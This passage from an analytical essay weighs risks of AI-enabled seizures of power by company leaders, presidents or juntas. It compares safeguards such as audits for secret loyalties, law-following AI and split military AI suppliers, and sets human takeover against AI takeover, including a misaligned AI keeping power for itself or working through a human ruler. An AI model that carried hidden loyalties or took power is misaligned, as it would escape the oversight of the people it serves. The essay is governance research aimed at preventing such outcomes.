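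More recent estimates measure slightly different things. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked AI experts about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of them would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 per cent chance that at least three would. If all eight countries faced the same independent risk, the 25 per cent estimate would imply a risk of about 12 per cent for each country and a 6 per cent chance for three or more, close to the experts' estimate.

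The 12 per cent is similar in size to Davidson's figure, but it is conditional on rapid AI progress and covers a shorter period. It also includes slow declines, and a country can count as authoritarian even if its army, courts and companies still limit its leader.

In a later interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gave no new estimate for a coup but put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50 per cent. Some paths depend more on an explosion than others. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army only after a very large one, but that a president could demand loyal military AI even if several companies had equally good systems. Doubt that an explosion will happen is therefore a reason to give more weight to heads of state and gradual concentration.

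Experts also worry about the gradual path. When CFR, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, their top concerns included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. But a list of concerns doesn't show how likely each one is, and none of these estimates divides the risk between presidents, generals and company leaders.

### What each safeguard changes

Some safeguards limit one kind of actor, such as company heads or governments. Others widen the ruling coalition, so that more people can say no. Still others keep power reversible by helping people detect and undo a seizure. The table groups the twelve areas of work in Longview's 2026 call by their main effect. The grouping is a judgement, and several areas could fit in more than one group.

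| Area | Main effect | Paths it affects most | How it could fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Better choices between the other areas | All | Detailed accounts of threats could give people ideas |
| Situation monitoring | Keeps power reversible | All | The most important steps may stay secret |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Keeps power reversible | Company leader | A state could use the same tools to control how companies train AI |
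| Frontier company policies | Limits one actor | Company leader, head of state | A company can drop a voluntary policy |
| Law-following AI | Keeps power reversible | Company leader, head of state, junta | A leader may change the law first |
| Oversight of AI in government | Limits one actor | Head of state, ruling party | A government that adopts AI too slowly could lose power to companies |
| Autonomous weapons | Limits one actor | Head of state, junta | Armies may abandon limits in a crisis |
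| Mass surveillance | Limits one actor | Head of state, ruling party | Strict limits could hinder legitimate policing |
| Political economy | Widens the coalition | Gradual concentration | Governments might nationalise AI, which could concentrate power further |
| AI tools for citizens | Widens the coalition | All | Plotters could use them to coordinate too |
| Computing power in democracies | Widens the coalition | Any path that could spread worldwide | A usurper in one of those democracies would inherit it |
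| Field-building | More people for the other areas | All | Publicity could make the subject partisan |

Company policies can limit governments as well as companies. Longview suggests that AI companies publish red lines on what they will supply to governments and under what conditions. It also suggests treating the logs of governments' AI systems as public records that officials must keep, and restricting who can see them so they don't become another surveillance tool.

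Davidson suggests widening the coalition within an army by having two companies supply its AI. One company's system could control a robot while the other's could shut it down, and each could check the other for secret loyalties. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone, the chance that both were would be 0.25 per cent. But the chance that at least one was would rise to almost 10 per cent, so a traitor would find the army easier to disable, though harder to command. The two systems would also give less protection than this calculation suggests if they shared training data or staff.

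Shared access can extend beyond the army. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch that can use it well. Otherwise a court might keep its legal powers but be unable to examine thousands of automated decisions before they take effect.

Reversibility depends partly on evidence that nobody can secretly alter. Longview's examples include keeping training logs that auditors can inspect and recording a digital fingerprint of a model's weights in an independent registry. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering. Longview also proposes ways for government AI to report illegal requests. Reporting could matter more than refusal alone, because Davidson thinks a plotter who controlled a tenth of the military's AI could still win if the rest did nothing.

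### Safeguards that survive a change in the ranking

The company leader and the president swap places in the ranking when the assumptions change slightly. A safeguard that lowers one risk but raises the other could therefore be good under one plausible ranking and bad under another.

Hadshar gives the example of audits for secret loyalties, which would make a company coup harder but would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Suppose an audit rule cuts the chance of a company takeover by one percentage point and raises the chance of a presidential takeover by the same amount. With the central losses of 3.8 for a company takeover and 3.1 for a presidential one, the rule prevents 0.007 units of expected loss. If neither regime spread beyond its own country, the losses would be 0.8 and 1.2, and the same rule would add 0.004 units.

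The rule is worthwhile in both cases only if it raises the president's chance by less than about two-thirds of a point for every point it takes from the company leader's. Audits by several independent bodies that report to the legislature as well as the executive are more likely to meet this condition than audits run by a ministry alone. The same applies to government oversight of AI companies in general.

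Four kinds of work seem worthwhile whichever path ranks first:

- Monitoring and transparency help against every path, because people can't resist what they don't know about. Davidson told Gultasli that transparency was the main measure he firmly supported. It need not involve heavy regulation, since governments could simply stop buying from companies that looked unsafe.
- Law-following AI makes illegal orders harder to carry out for presidents, generals and company leaders alike. It does little against gradual concentration, which may be entirely legal.
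- AI capacity for courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strengthens those who oppose any usurper. Hadshar would choose tools that help people understand events if she had to pick one area, because they help against deliberate seizures, economic concentration and other problems from AI.
- Dividing command of autonomous weapons makes a president's or a general's seizure harder, and also limits what a company leader could do with one compromised system.

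While the top four scenarios are too close to separate, foundational research is also worthwhile if its results could change where money goes. Work on surveillance and political economy is valuable too, but its priority depends more on the ranking. Surveillance limits matter most to someone who fears governments, and new ways to tax and share AI income to someone who fears gradual concentration.

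Building data centres in more democracies is harder to judge. Longview wants democracies to share computing power among themselves and stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. Sharing it would let other countries keep some leverage over a usurper, but trying to stay ahead could intensify the race to build advanced AI.

### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

Preventing people from seizing power can also change the chance that AI itself takes over. Davidson told AXRP that he ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but first as a place for extra effort, because so few people worked on them. Elsewhere he has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. One reason to think so is that developers at least try to train AI to care about people, while those who seize power may be unusually likely not to care. But if AI took over despite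 its training, the training would have failed, and the AI might value nothing that people value.

Preventing a human takeover could also backfire by leaving room for a worse takeover by AI, as the online commenter's arithmetic showed. Let h be the share of the future's value that a human takeover would destroy, and q the chance that AI would take over if that human takeover did not happen. If AI takeover destroys everything of value, preventing a human takeover saves h but loses q in expectation, for a net benefit of h − q.

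| Share lost in a human takeover (h) | Net benefit if q is 5% | Net benefit if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 50% | +0.45 | +0.30 |
| 100% | +0.95 | +0.80 |

The commenter assumed that q equals the general chance of AI takeover, which many researchers put above 10 per cent. Finnveden replied that q is probably lower. Someone who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust AI with enormous power and can't easily use people to check it, since most people oppose the plan. That gives misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to keep power for itself. If the AI hands power to the human leader anyway, its developers have probably aligned it well, so AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

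Finnveden's argument is weaker if misaligned AI would benefit from working through a human ruler for a while, because the ruler's apparent success would then be a stage of AI takeover. A country where such a coup can succeed has also probably neglected security measures that protect against both human and AI takeover, which is a reason to expect a higher q. Finnveden agreed that people who consider human takeover a tenth as bad as AI takeover should check carefully how each safeguard affects the risk of AI takeover.

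Many safeguards reduce both risks directly. Audits can find a hidden goal whether a person or an AI system put it there. Suppose audits lower the probability of human takeover by one percentage point and the probability of AI takeover by half a point, and that no takeover happens in the cases where they prevent AI takeover. Even with the commenter's assumptions, an h of 10 per cent and a q of 20 per cent, preventing human takeover loses 0.1 points of the future's value and preventing AI takeover gains 0.5, for a net gain of 0.4 points.

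The two aims conflict most over whether to merge AI development into a single project. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, but also no rivals to keep it in check. Suppose that keeping several projects lowers the risk of human takeover by one percentage point but raises the risk of AI takeover by half a point, and that q is 5 per cent. Keeping them separate is then worthwhile only if a human takeover would destroy more than 55 per cent of the future's value.

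Davidson thinks a very carefully designed single project could lower the risk of a coup, because today's protections are so poor. But Davidson thinks several well-regulated projects would be safer still. Hadshar favours a compromise based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed a global satellite network. Under this model, an international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several companies.

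Progress on alignment can have the opposite side effect. A sensible president would not put AI in control of a robot army if it might turn on its owner. If everyone knew that researchers had solved alignment, that risk would no longer deter a president, and safeguards against human misuse would matter more.

### Whether to publish rankings at all

A ranking could help someone to justify seizing power. The junta's central loss is 0.5 and the company leader's is 3.8. A general who believed that, without a coup, a company leader had more than about a 13 per cent chance of taking power could claim that a coup would reduce expected harm. This kind of reasoning has a bad record. During the Cold War, both superpowers supported dictators whom they considered the lesser evil.

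The general's calculation assumes that the coup would certainly prevent the company takeover and that the junta would stay within one country. If the junta spread worldwide, its loss would be 12, and no probability of a company takeover could justify the coup. The general would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the threat. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the option of stopping the company leader through courts, regulators or the legislature, which would prevent the takeover without a coup.

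People could also use a ranking with biased severity scores to justify safeguards that restrict only their opponents. Even honest work can politicise the subject and make it harder to form a broad coalition against all seizures of power. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity could also lead people to try to take power because they expect others to do so.

People compare possible rulers whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. Hadshar expects that, if asked to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some people would firmly choose the government and others Google. Officials who decide how much power to give governments over AI companies also have to weigh the risk of rule by a government against the risk of rule by a company. A published ranking at least lets critics see the assumptions, change them and find out whether the recommended safeguards change too.

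Authors can make misuse less likely by ranking roles instead of living people, giving ranges, and comparing every seizure of power with a future without one. Longview excludes partisan proposals and any that aim to influence elections. Hadshar recommends keeping public work abstract and its language dull. Her 80,000 Hours article was originally about "AI-enabled coups", but she broadened it to "extreme power concentration", partly because people seemed less likely to fight over that title.
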